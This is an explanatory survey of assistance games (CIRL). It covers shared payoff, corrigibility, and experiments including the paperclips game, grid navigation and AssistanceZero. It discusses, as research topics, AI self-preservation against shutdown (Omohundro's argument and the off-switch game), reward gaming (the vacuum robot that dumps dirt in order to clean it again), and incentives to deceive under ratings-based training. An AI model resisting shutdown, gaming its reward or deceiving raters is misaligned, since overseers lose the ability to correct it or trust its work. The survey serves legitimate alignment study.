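# Shared payoff, corrigibility and epistemic risk aversion in assistance games

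## What an assistance game is and what is claimed for it

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a human and a machine that work together for the human's benefit. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The machine (researchers call it "the robot", even if it has no body) has to infer this from what the human does. Four computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the model its best-known form in 2016. They wanted a way to build machines that serve people's goals when nobody can write those goals down completely. Researchers have since claimed, in one form or another, that a robot that plays the game well has three safety properties: its payoff is the human's own reward, it accepts correction and shutdown, and it is cautious when unsure what the human values.

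### Machines with a fixed objective

Most AI research has worked within what Stuart Russell calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this model breaks down outside the laboratory, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly.

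*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for the action of cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguishes this kind of failure from the more familiar kind, in which a system is not good enough at its task. Better computer vision makes a self-driving car crash less often, but a better optimiser only makes the vacuum robot dump its dirt more efficiently. He expects badly stated objectives to do more harm as AI improves, partly because more capable systems exploit the gap between the stated and intended goals more effectively, and partly because people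 will use them where more is at stake.

Russell's real-world example is social media. He argues that algorithms that choose content to maximise clicks will learn to change their users so that the users click more predictably. His evidence for this is thin (he cites a magazine article he co-wrote), but the incentive he describes is real.

A wrong objective would matter much less if people could always stop the machine. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running, even if it places no value on its own survival, because it would do worse at that goal once switched off. Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses Omohundro's argument against the view, held by some AI researchers, that a machine has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone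 programs it to preserve itself. The argument assumes a machine that, unlike a vacuum cleaner, can represent its own off switch and work out what would happen if someone pressed it. For such a machine, a fixed and wrong objective leads to harmful behaviour and also gives it a motive to prevent anyone from ending that behaviour.

### Basic terms

Seven terms recur in everything that follows, and a robot that helps with breakfast can illustrate all of them.

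A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome, such as +5 for hot coffee on the table at seven and -20 for a flooded kitchen. A *policy* is a complete rule for choosing actions, such as "brew if the human is up and the pot is empty, otherwise do nothing". The *expected value* of an action is the average of its possible rewards, each weighted by its probability. If brewing produces the coffee nine times in ten and the flood one time in ten, its expected value is 0.9 × 5 - 0.1 × 20 = 2.5.

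The robot's *belief* is its probability distribution over what the human's reward function might be. This belief is called a *prior* before the robot has observed anything and a *posterior* after an observation. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the human is equally likely to be a coffee drinker or a tea drinker. Suppose also that coffee drinkers open the coffee tin first on nine mornings out of ten, and tea drinkers on one morning out of ten. If the robot sees the human open the coffee tin first, it updates its belief using Bayes' rule, and the probability it gives to "coffee drinker" rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

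*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward function. For example, one could infer that someone who walks past the kettle every morning to make coffee probably values coffee highly.

IRL alone seems to solve the problem of wrong objectives, and some people hoped it would. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on LessWrong, recalls the plan to run IRL on a large library of recorded human behaviour, recover a reward function that represents human values, and train an AI to maximise it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds two flaws in the simple version of this idea. The first is that a robot that adopts the human's reward function as its own will want coffee for itself, when it was meant to bring coffee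 to the human. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the objective of maximising the human's reward.

The other, more fundamental flaw is that IRL assumes the human does the task efficiently while a passive machine watches. Watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. A person who knows that the robot is learning will slow down, explain the steps, and point out where the spare filters are. The robot might ask what a button does. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Hadfield-Menell emphasized that people behave differently when they know a machine is watching. He thinks that this incentive to communicate drives much of alignment, the matching of a machine's goals to human ones.

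### The elements of the game

The 2016 formalisation takes its name from that paper: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. It is a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state of the world and on what the players now do. A CIRL game has these parts:

- a set of world states (the pot is full or empty, the human is up or asleep), with a rule that gives the probability of each next state;
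- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the robot, which need not be alike;
- a reward parameter, written θ, which fixes which of the possible reward functions is the human's;
- a prior over starting states and values of θ, which both players know;
- one reward function, which depends on the state, both actions and θ, and which pays the same amount to both players at every step;
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

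The game begins with a random draw of θ, which the human sees but the robot does not. θ stays the same throughout. At each step, both players observe the state and choose their actions. Each then sees the other's action, both receive the reward, and the game moves to the next state. In some later versions, the players take turns. For instance, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the human move first at every step so that the robot can respond to the human's action.

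The robot "receives" a payoff only in the sense that the payoff is the standard for scoring its behaviour. In the formal definition, the robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions it has observed, never on the rewards. If the robot could observe its rewards, it would soon learn θ from them, and the game would be pointless.

The common prior assumption also requires the human to know the robot's starting belief about human goals, which is a lot to expect of a new user. With this knowledge, the human can predict what the robot will conclude from each action, and so choose actions that teach the robot those goals.

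### Origins and name

The idea of a helper that shares a person's objective without knowing it is older than CIRL. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, a conference paper of 2007, described an assistant that watches a person pursue a goal and picks actions to reduce the person's overall cost, with the goal itself as the hidden part of the problem. Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, introduced the name "hidden-goal MDP" for this kind of model three years later. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the one-player counterpart of a Markov game.)

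The fullest account is the journal article that Fern, Natarajan and colleagues published in 2014, again titled *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. The hidden goal might be the dish someone wants to cook or the folder a computer user is trying to reach. The assistant sees every action, can always choose to do nothing, and tries to maximise total reward measured from the person's point of view. Fern and his colleagues tested the approach with human subjects in two game-like computer environments and on folder navigation, where the assistant offered shortcuts to the predicted destination. It substantially reduced users' effort in all three. These tasks were modest, but they show that the framework began as a way to make software helpful, some years before anyone connected it with claims about shutdown.

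In the hidden-goal model, the person follows a fixed policy, which the assistant treats as part of its environment. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell introduced CIRL, in which the person is a player who can choose an action partly to inform the robot. They count the hidden-goal model as a special case of CIRL, with θ standing for the goal.

"Assistance game" has since become the usual name. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, another LessWrong post, explains that the name changed because "cooperative" already had a meaning in game theory. A cooperative game there is usually one in which players can make binding agreements, while in CIRL the word means only that the two players have the same payoff. Many authors now treat the names as synonyms. Russell writes that assistance games were "originally known as" CIRL games, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for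 Assistance Games* (2026) also equates the two. Hadfield-Menell, however, said on AXRP that CIRL is a subclass of assistance games, meant as the simplest base case, and his thesis describes it the same way. His usage is more convenient because it allows for assistance games with several humans, or with a human who does not know her own preferences, and keeps "CIRL" for the 2016 formalisation.

### The three claims

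Stated for a robot that plays an assistance game well, the claims are these:

1. Shared payoff: the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, whatever that turns out to be.
2. Corrigibility: the robot accepts correction and shutdown, and does nothing to prevent, provoke or evade them.
3. Epistemic risk aversion: the robot prefers options whose value to the human is well known over options of equal or higher expected value whose value is uncertain.

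Russell has been the main public advocate of the framework. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he proposed three principles for building AI: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The safety claims are supposed to follow from these instructions to the designer. Researchers still use the principles to formalise alignment, for instance in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). Others value the framework chiefly as a way to build better assistants. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents it as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training AI on people's ratings of its outputs.

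The shared payoff holds by definition inside the model, so the dispute is over whether real people meet the definition's requirements. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. It argues that if Berlin was right, the "true utility function" the robot is supposed to estimate does not exist, and that uncertainty about which function a person has does not account for the possibility that the person has none.

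*The Off-Switch Game* proves corrigibility for a robot that is uncertain what the human wants and faces a human who chooses rationally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still claimed the property in 2026 for the robot strategy they derive. The objections concern the assumptions. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* credits Ryan Carey and others with the point that the result can fail when an error in the robot's model makes it compute the wrong probabilities. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

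Epistemic risk aversion is harder to attribute to a source. Neither of the 2016 papers uses the phrase, so it has to be defined by its content. "Epistemic" refers to risk that comes from the robot's ignorance of what the human values, as opposed to chance in the world, such as a coin toss with known stakes. The closest claim in Russell's chapter is that the robot will generally behave in a "minimally invasive" way, to avoid changing features of the world whose value it does not know. This is much weaker than a general preference for the known over the uncertain. It also fits poorly with the CIRL paper, whose robot maximises expected reward and is in that sense risk-neutral. A robot's readiness to ask the human does not show that it is risk-averse, because it can ask whenever asking raises its expected reward and still gamble whenever it has to decide alone.

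Hadfield-Menell claims less for assistance games than some of their admirers do. He said on AXRP that they are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and that designing a present-day system as the solution to one would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own. He thought current inference methods could not track uncertainty about human goals well enough in a system powerful enough to be dangerous.

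### A running example

A single decision can illustrate all three claims. A robot tidying a garage finds a shelf of old boxes that it could throw out. It assigns probability 0.9 to the human seeing the boxes as clutter, in which case throwing them out is worth +10 to her, and probability 0.1 to her treasuring them, in which case throwing them out is worth -50. The robot is certain about what is in the boxes and what the dustmen will do with them, and is uncertain only about θ.

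It has three options, the same three as in the off-switch game, a one-shot assistance game. It can throw the boxes out at once. It can switch itself off, which counts as 0 by convention. Or it can propose to throw them out and wait while the human allows or stops the action; leaving the decision to her in this way, when the robot could have acted without asking, is *deference*. The expected value of acting at once is

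0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (-50) = 9 - 5 = 4.

For a robot that looks only at expected reward, acting at once is therefore better than switching off (4 against 0), even though one time in ten the human loses something she treasured. The value of waiting depends on how she decides.

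## Shared payoff: one reward, known only to the human

The garage robot scores each option solely by what the outcome is worth to the human. In an assistance game, the two earn the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. Saying that they "share a goal" is ambiguous, because it could also mean that they both know the reward.

### The formal definition

In the 2016 CIRL paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the game as

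M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩,

where the symbols stand, in order, for the world states, the two players' actions, the rule for the next state, the possible values of θ with the reward function, the prior and the discount factor. At each step t, the state sₜ, the human's action aᴴₜ, the robot's action aᴿₜ and θ determine the reward that both players receive:

rₜ = R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ).

The human can base her choices on θ and the history of play, the robot on the history alone. Any pair of policies has a single value, the expected sum of discounted rewards E[Σ γᵗrₜ], and this is the same number for both players. Neither can gain at the other's expense, so it makes sense to speak of the best pair of policies for the two together. (How a human and a robot would actually arrive at that pair is a separate problem.)

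The robot's payoff depends on θ, but the robot doesn't know θ when it chooses, so a robot with a shared payoff can be wrong by its own standard. Suppose the garage robot throws the boxes out and the human turns out to treasure them. The robot's payoff is then -50, even though it was 90% confident that the boxes were clutter and had calculated an expected payoff of 4.

In later variants of the game, the players still share a payoff and the human still knows something the assistant doesn't. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human observes a hidden state of the world, the assistant observes only her actions, and the two repeatedly try to maximise a common reward. The paper measures success by "assistance regret", the gap between the pair's reward and the reward the best joint policies would have achieved in hindsight. It doesn't measure whether the assistant's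 beliefs about the hidden state were correct.

A robot that comes to want coffee for itself has a different payoff from the human, even if it has inferred her reward perfectly, because the "me" in "me with coffee" now refers to the robot. In a CIRL game, the reward function applies to a world that contains both players, so both get reward when the human has coffee and neither does when the robot has it. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that gets this right. It watches someone's morning routine and, the next day, makes the coffee while she is still washing her face. She never demonstrated that, so the robot could not have learned it by imitation.

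### Principals and agents

Economists have long studied a pair that looks similar, an employer (the principal) and an employee (the agent). The employer sets incentives so that the employee will maximise the employer's profit, but the employee has desires of his own. Steven Kerr collected examples of how this goes wrong in his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". In an example Hadfield-Menell repeats from the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores will spend lessons on exam technique and neglect skills that are hard to test, such as creative problem solving.

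This is close enough to the vacuum robot and its dirt that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, propose borrowing the economists' analysis. In theory, a contract that covered every contingency would align the two parties perfectly. Real contracts have gaps because their drafters overlook something, decide it is not worth writing down, or know they could never prove a breach in court. People who write reward functions also overlook things or decide that some are not worth specifying.

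An employee would still have his own interests even if his employer could state hers perfectly. By contrast, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, because anyone who could characterise the correct reward function could program it into the machine. Some of the problems with contracts then disappear. An employee may keep quiet about a gap in his contract that favours him, but a robot with a shared payoff gains nothing by doing so. Hadfield-Menell notes that such strategic behaviour returns when a second human is involved, for example when a system's designer and its user want different things.

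"Entirely" is true of the model, because its definition stipulates the robot's payoff, but it is too strong for real machines. A designer who knew the right reward function would still have to build a machine that pursued it, and a machine that learns by trial and error might end up pursuing something else.

An employee is also easier to direct than a machine in one respect. When his contract doesn't cover a situation, he can rely on common sense and on what the people around him expect. Hadfield-Menell thinks AI systems will need some equivalent of this.

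### Learning a reward first and optimising it afterwards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first learn a reward function from people's feedback and then train the assistant to maximise it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes an older two-stage plan, which was to infer human values from recorded behaviour and then optimise them. In both cases, the machine's objective is an estimate of what people want.

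Suppose a robot learned about the garage in this way and settled on the most probable answer, that the boxes are clutter. Its objective now assigns +10 to throwing them out. If the human runs in and takes one of the boxes back, the robot has no use for this observation, because its objective no longer refers to her. In an assistance game, the same observation would change the robot's belief about θ, and therefore the expected value of continuing to throw out the boxes.

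*AssistanceZero* says that assistance games account for the interaction between assistant and user and for the assistant's uncertainty about the user's goal. It also claims that they remove incentives for deception. This is plausible because an assistant that maximises a reward learned from people's ratings can gain by giving a false impression of good work, if people rate that work highly. In an assistance game, the assistant's payoff is the work's actual value to the user, which a false impression does not increase.

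The contrast is less sharp in practice. Hadfield-Menell pointed out on AXRP that collecting data, stopping, and then testing is mainly an academic practice. Deployed systems keep learning from new data while their developers adjust the goals. A robot that will never receive more evidence loses nothing by treating its learning as finished and maximising the average of the rewards it thinks possible. The two-stage approach does worse when evidence would keep arriving, or when the human would have behaved differently if she had known how the robot would use her example.

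### Why the human teaches and the robot learns

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim that the common payoff leads the human to teach and the robot to learn, although the CIRL definition gives them neither goal. The human earns reward from the robot's actions as well as her own. The robot's actions depend on its belief about θ, which in turn depends on what it sees her do. Her actions therefore affect her payoff both directly and through the robot's later choices, and she will accept a smaller direct reward if the improvement in those choices adds more reward than she gives up.

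The robot's payoff depends on θ, which it cannot observe. Free evidence about θ raises the robot's expected payoff whenever that evidence might change what the robot does.

A roll of tape is enough to show both incentives in the garage. Suppose that before the robot starts, the human can tape off the shelf, at a cost of 1 in time and trouble. If she treasures the boxes, the tape costs her 1 and saves her 50, provided that the robot takes it as a request to leave them alone. If she sees them as clutter, she does nothing. The robot can then learn from a shelf without tape as well, because an owner who treasured the boxes would have used some. It leaves a taped shelf alone and clears a bare one, and the expected payoff is

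0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (-1) = 8.9,

compared with 4 for a robot that acts on its prior. Neither of them needed a separate reward for labelling shelves or reading labels.

This argument holds only if the human knows that the robot is learning and has a fair idea of how it will interpret her. The robot must also have later choices to improve, which it doesn't on the last move of a game, and the information must be able to affect a decision. Researchers on "optimal teaching" aim to find the examples that train a learner most efficiently. In CIRL, efficient learning is a by-product of pursuing the shared reward, so both players will stop teaching and learning as soon as doing so no longer increases that reward.

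Teaching in this sense includes talking. Hadfield-Menell remarked on AXRP that a person cannot describe her goals in words to an ordinary IRL system, and can only show it how she would like it to talk. The system treats her sentences as behaviour she finds rewarding in itself. To communicate her goals in words, she has to speak in order to influence what the system does later, and the system has to interpret her words as having that purpose.

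In a simulation in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, a human tells the robot which action she prefers in each situation, making mistakes more or less often. The robot learns slowly from a careless human, but it can eventually help her a great deal because she does badly alone. It learns faster from a careful human but can improve less on what she does alone, and being careful takes attention and effort. How much care she should take depends partly on how long the robot will be able to use what it learns.

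### The paperclips-and-staples game

To prove that the incentive to teach can change what the human does, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game about office supplies. The reward parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and gives the worth of a paperclip, while a staple is worth 1 - θ. A batch of p paperclips and q staples therefore pays

R = θp + (1 - θ)q.

The human knows θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over it. The human moves first and makes two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, which ends the game. The robot's batch is so much bigger than hers that her two items matter mainly for what the robot learns from them.

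Suppose first that she ignores the robot. Two staples are worth 2(1 - θ) to her, one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three options tie, and the paper has her make one of each. Her choice is an "expert" demonstration because it earns as much as possible from the task itself.

If a robot that expects an expert sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. On average, 90 staples are then worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5, so the robot makes 90 staples. By symmetry, if it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. Ninety of either kind would then be worth 45, so it makes 50 of each.

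Now let the human take the robot's response into account. In effect, she is choosing one of the rows of this table.

| She makes | The robot then makes | Total | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92(1 - θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 92θ |

Staples beat the even split when 92(1 - θ) > 51, or θ < 41/92 (about 0.446). Paperclips beat it when 92θ > 51, or θ > 51/92 (about 0.554). She does best to make one of each when θ is in the interval [41/92, 51/92].

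If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 by making one of each. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. She gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice.

The robot has no reason to change its response once it understands what she is doing. If she makes one of each, the robot now learns only that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, but the mean is still 0.5, so making 50 of each is still best. If she makes two staples, θ must now be below 41/92, which favours staples even more strongly. Each player's policy is a best response to the other's.

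The expert's policy fails this test because, although IRL is the robot's best response to an expert, an expert demonstration is not always the human's best response to a robot that uses IRL. Designers who assume that people will demonstrate a task efficiently therefore give those people a reason not to. The false assumption does no harm in this game. When θ = 0.49, the robot wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 but still makes the right batch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not expect such assumptions always to be harmless, since inaccurate assumptions about users are notorious for exposing bugs in software.

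The game also shows when teaching isn't worthwhile. A robot that knew θ would make 50 of each whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9, which is a slightly wider interval than the human's. At θ = 0.445, she would gain only 0.05 from the robot's better choice but lose 0.11 by demonstrating it, so she makes two staples and the robot makes a slightly worse choice.

The average gain from teaching is tiny, however. Over all values of θ, the pair earns an average of 69 if she acts as an expert and about 69.27 if she teaches, an improvement of 0.4%. This is enough for the proof, which needs only one game in which the human does better by departing from the expert's policy. But it is weak evidence of how much teaching would matter in a larger task.

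### The grid-navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulation where the robot had more to learn. The world is a grid, and the reward of each square depends on how close it is to a few fixed points, called features. One version had 3 features and the other had 10. θ gives each feature a weight between -1 and 1, so being near one can raise or lower the reward. Both players know where the features are, but only the human knows the weights.

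In the first half of the game, the human starts in the middle of the map and steers while the robot watches. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. It estimates the weights with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes the demonstrator favours high-reward paths without always choosing the best one.

Both kinds of human in the experiment were computer programs. The expert demonstrator maximised its reward during the demonstration. In the paper's illustration, it goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is and little else. The instructive demonstrator instead chose the path τ that maximised

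φ(τ)·θ - η‖μ(θ) - φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is a tally, added up along the path, of how close the path is to each point, and μ(θ) is the tally the robot would expect from someone with weights θ. The first term is the reward along the path. The second is a penalty, scaled by η, for showing the robot a tally that differs from μ(θ). In the same illustration, this demonstrator visits both good areas on the map, and the robot's estimate is much closer to the truth.

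The researchers sampled 500 sets of weights and ran both demonstrators on the same sets. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimated weights instead of the true ones. They also measured how far the estimated rewards were from the true rewards, and how far the behaviour predicted from the estimated weights was from the behaviour predicted from the true weights (as a KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Hadfield-Menell gives the average of each measure in his thesis, and lower is better for all three.

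| Measure | 3 features, expert | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, expert | 10 features, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Error in predicted behaviour | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Error in estimated rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations reduced regret by 98% with 3 features and by 73% with 10. The instructive demonstrator did significantly better on every measure, but its advantage on the two secondary measures was smaller with 10 features. The researchers take this as a sign that fewer features are easier to teach.

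With 10 features, the robot's estimate of the rewards was still poor after an instructive demonstration (an error of 13.3, against 15.3 after an expert one), but the robot lost far less reward by acting on it. This is probably because the instructive rule is designed to show the robot how to divide its time between the points, and roughly the same division is best for many different reward functions. A robot can therefore act well on a mistaken estimate, at least on the map where it learned. On a different map, the remaining errors might lead it to lose more reward.

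In a follow-up, the researchers varied how close to optimal the robot expected the demonstrator to be. Regret was lowest for intermediate values. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path. If it expects perfection, the demonstrator can't indicate which set of weights is right, because many sets have the same best path.

These are large effects, but the set-up favoured teaching. The instructive demonstrator knew which algorithm the robot used, and the true reward was always a weighted sum of features that both players knew. The experiment supports the claim that a human who understands how her robot learns has much to gain by teaching it. It had no human participants, so it cannot show that people would teach, or teach well, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will. Hadfield-Menell later cited a user study by Carroll and colleagues as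 some evidence for this. People in that study showed signs of teaching their robot partner, and could make up for some of its mistakes as they came to understand it better.

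## How human and robot arrive at a joint strategy

Two players who want the same outcome can still miss it if they misunderstand each other. The tape in the garage worked because the robot read it as a request to leave the shelf alone, but tape doesn't inherently mean that. What the robot can infer from a taped shelf depends on the human's whole strategy, including when she would have used tape and when she would not, but the robot sees only one action.

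### Two stickers

Suppose the human has no tape, only red and blue stickers, and putting one on the shelf doesn't reduce their payoff. She could mark treasured boxes red and clutter blue, while the robot leaves red shelves alone and clears blue ones. They earn 10 when the boxes are clutter and 0 when she treasures them, an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The opposite code works just as well. But if they pick different codes, the robot leaves the clutter and throws out the treasures, for an average of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (-50) = -5.

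| | Robot leaves red, clears blue | Robot clears red, leaves blue |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks treasures red | 9 | -5 |
| Human marks treasures blue | -5 | 9 |

The payoff of -5 is lower than the payoff from ignoring the sticker and clearing the shelf (4) or from switching off (0). Neither player has reasoned badly, since each is playing one half of an optimal pair of strategies.

A robot that thinks the two codes equally likely learns nothing from either colour, so it clears the shelf for an expected payoff of 4. If the human expects it to ignore stickers, she has no reason to choose colours carefully. They are then stuck at 4 when they could have had 9, because each is already responding as well as possible to the other.

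Costs can break the tie. The opposite code for tape puts it on clutter and not on treasures, but the human would then pay for tape nine times out of ten, and the average would be 0.9 × (10 - 1) = 8.1 instead of 8.9. Two players who both look for the best pair will therefore settle on the same code for tape, but they have no such reason to agree on one for stickers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this problem in a footnote to the CIRL paper and leave it to future work. They distinguish computing the best pair of policies from "solving" the game, because a real robot also has to cope with uncertainty about what its partner will do.

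### Reducing two players to one

They do provide an easier way to compute the best pair, by turning the game into a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), in which a single agent acts in a world whose state it cannot fully see. Games in which several players hold private information are usually much harder to solve, because each player has to allow for everything the others may have seen. General algorithms for them take time that grows doubly exponentially. In CIRL, however, the human's knowledge of θ is the only private information.

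The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but does not see θ. At each step:

1. The coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ.
2. The human looks up her own θ in the rule and does what it prescribes.
3. The coordinator sees her action. Since it knows the rule, it can use Bayes' rule to update its belief about θ.
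4. The world moves to its next state, and the coordinator issues new instructions.

The coordinator's hidden state is the world state together with θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. A garage with two world states (boxes on the shelf, boxes gone) and two values of θ has four. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. So some best pair depends only on the current world state and the robot's belief about θ, and the robot doesn't need to remember how it formed that belief.

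The reduction in complexity is exponential, but the problem can still be very hard. POMDPs are themselves difficult to solve, and the coordinator has to choose among rules that assign a human action to each value of θ. If the human has 10 actions and θ has 20 possible values, there are 10²⁰ such rules at every step.

Positing a coordinator also assumes away the sticker problem, because the coordinator picks one code and gives it to both players. The best pair is what the players can achieve, in the paper's words, "if they can coordinate perfectly before **H** observes θ". Engineers can program the robot in advance, but nobody can program the human, who had her preferences long before the robot arrived. The robot also can't compute its belief without knowing which rule she is following. The value of the best pair is therefore an upper limit on what a real pair can earn.

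A designer can avoid the need for human and robot to agree on a strategy by predicting how people behave and looking for the robot policy that does best given that behaviour. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that this problem is also a single-agent POMDP. The human becomes part of the robot's environment, as in the older hidden-goal model, and the designer must now predict her behaviour accurately.

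### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, describes what is probably the largest assistance game tackled in this way. A human builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. The plan, θ, specifies which of ten block types (including air) belongs at each place in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier studies had fewer than 20. Both players earn +1 when either places or removes a block correctly and -1 when either makes a mistake.

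The researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. They then tried rewarding it only for its own blocks. This helped slightly but abandoned the shared payoff, and they warn that such an assistant could have an incentive to stop the human from building so that it can build instead.

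Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero plans by simulating possible moves, which requires knowing what each move leads to and what it is worth. An assistant knows neither, because both depend on a human whose goal it cannot see. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs: promising actions for the assistant, the reward still to come, the probability of each block type at each place in the finished house, and the human's probable next action. It works as follows:

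1. Starting from the current position, the assistant simulates one of its own actions. It favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations, that the network recommends, or that it has seldom tried.
2. It draws a human action from the network's prediction and works out the resulting position.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the network's predictions about the finished house.
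4. It continues until it reaches a position that it has not simulated before. It then uses the network to estimate the reward still to come, and updates its estimates for all the actions that led there.
5. After many such simulations, it chooses a real action, favouring those it selected most often.
6. Between batches of play, the training program adjusts the network. It moves the recommended actions towards those the search preferred, and the other three outputs towards the reward, house and human actions that actually occurred.

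The training program can use the true house in step 6 because it set the goal itself. A penalty keeps new predictions about the house close to earlier ones, since the network otherwise overfits to the most recent houses. These predictions serve as an approximate belief about θ. A computer can handle about a thousand places with ten block types each, but it could not list 10⁴⁰⁰ probabilities.

All of this depends on how the human is simulated. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human players, using 18 recorded sessions with five people. Models that simply maximised reward predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people do. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, finishing 71% of a house in 20 minutes, while people finished 95%. The best compromise, which combined imitation with planning, predicted actions almost as well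 as pure imitation and finished 91%. Assistants trained with the pure reward maximisers were the least helpful. This is awkward for theoretical work on assistance games, much of which assumes that the human simply maximises reward.

The table gives average results on houses outside the training set. The PPO comparison used an imitation model as the human. The later comparison used the model that combines imitation with planning, and tested two assistants built like today's commercial ones. One learned to predict what a human builder would do next, as code-completion tools do. The other was also fine-tuned on recordings of an expert human assistant.

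| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
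| Imitation and planning | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

After training, AssistanceZero does just as well when it skips the simulations and follows the network's recommended actions, so its advantage over PPO comes from better training rather than extra computation during play. The comparison with the commercial-style assistants is less fair, because AssistanceZero trained with the same simulated human used to test it. The researchers did not compare it with full RLHF because they saw no straightforward way to apply that method to this game.

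A study with 16 human participants is better evidence. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They did not know what kind of assistant they had. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Laidlaw and colleagues say in one place that AssistanceZero is nearly as helpful as the expert and in another that there is a "sizeable gap" between them. The difference of 0.9 points fits the second description better.

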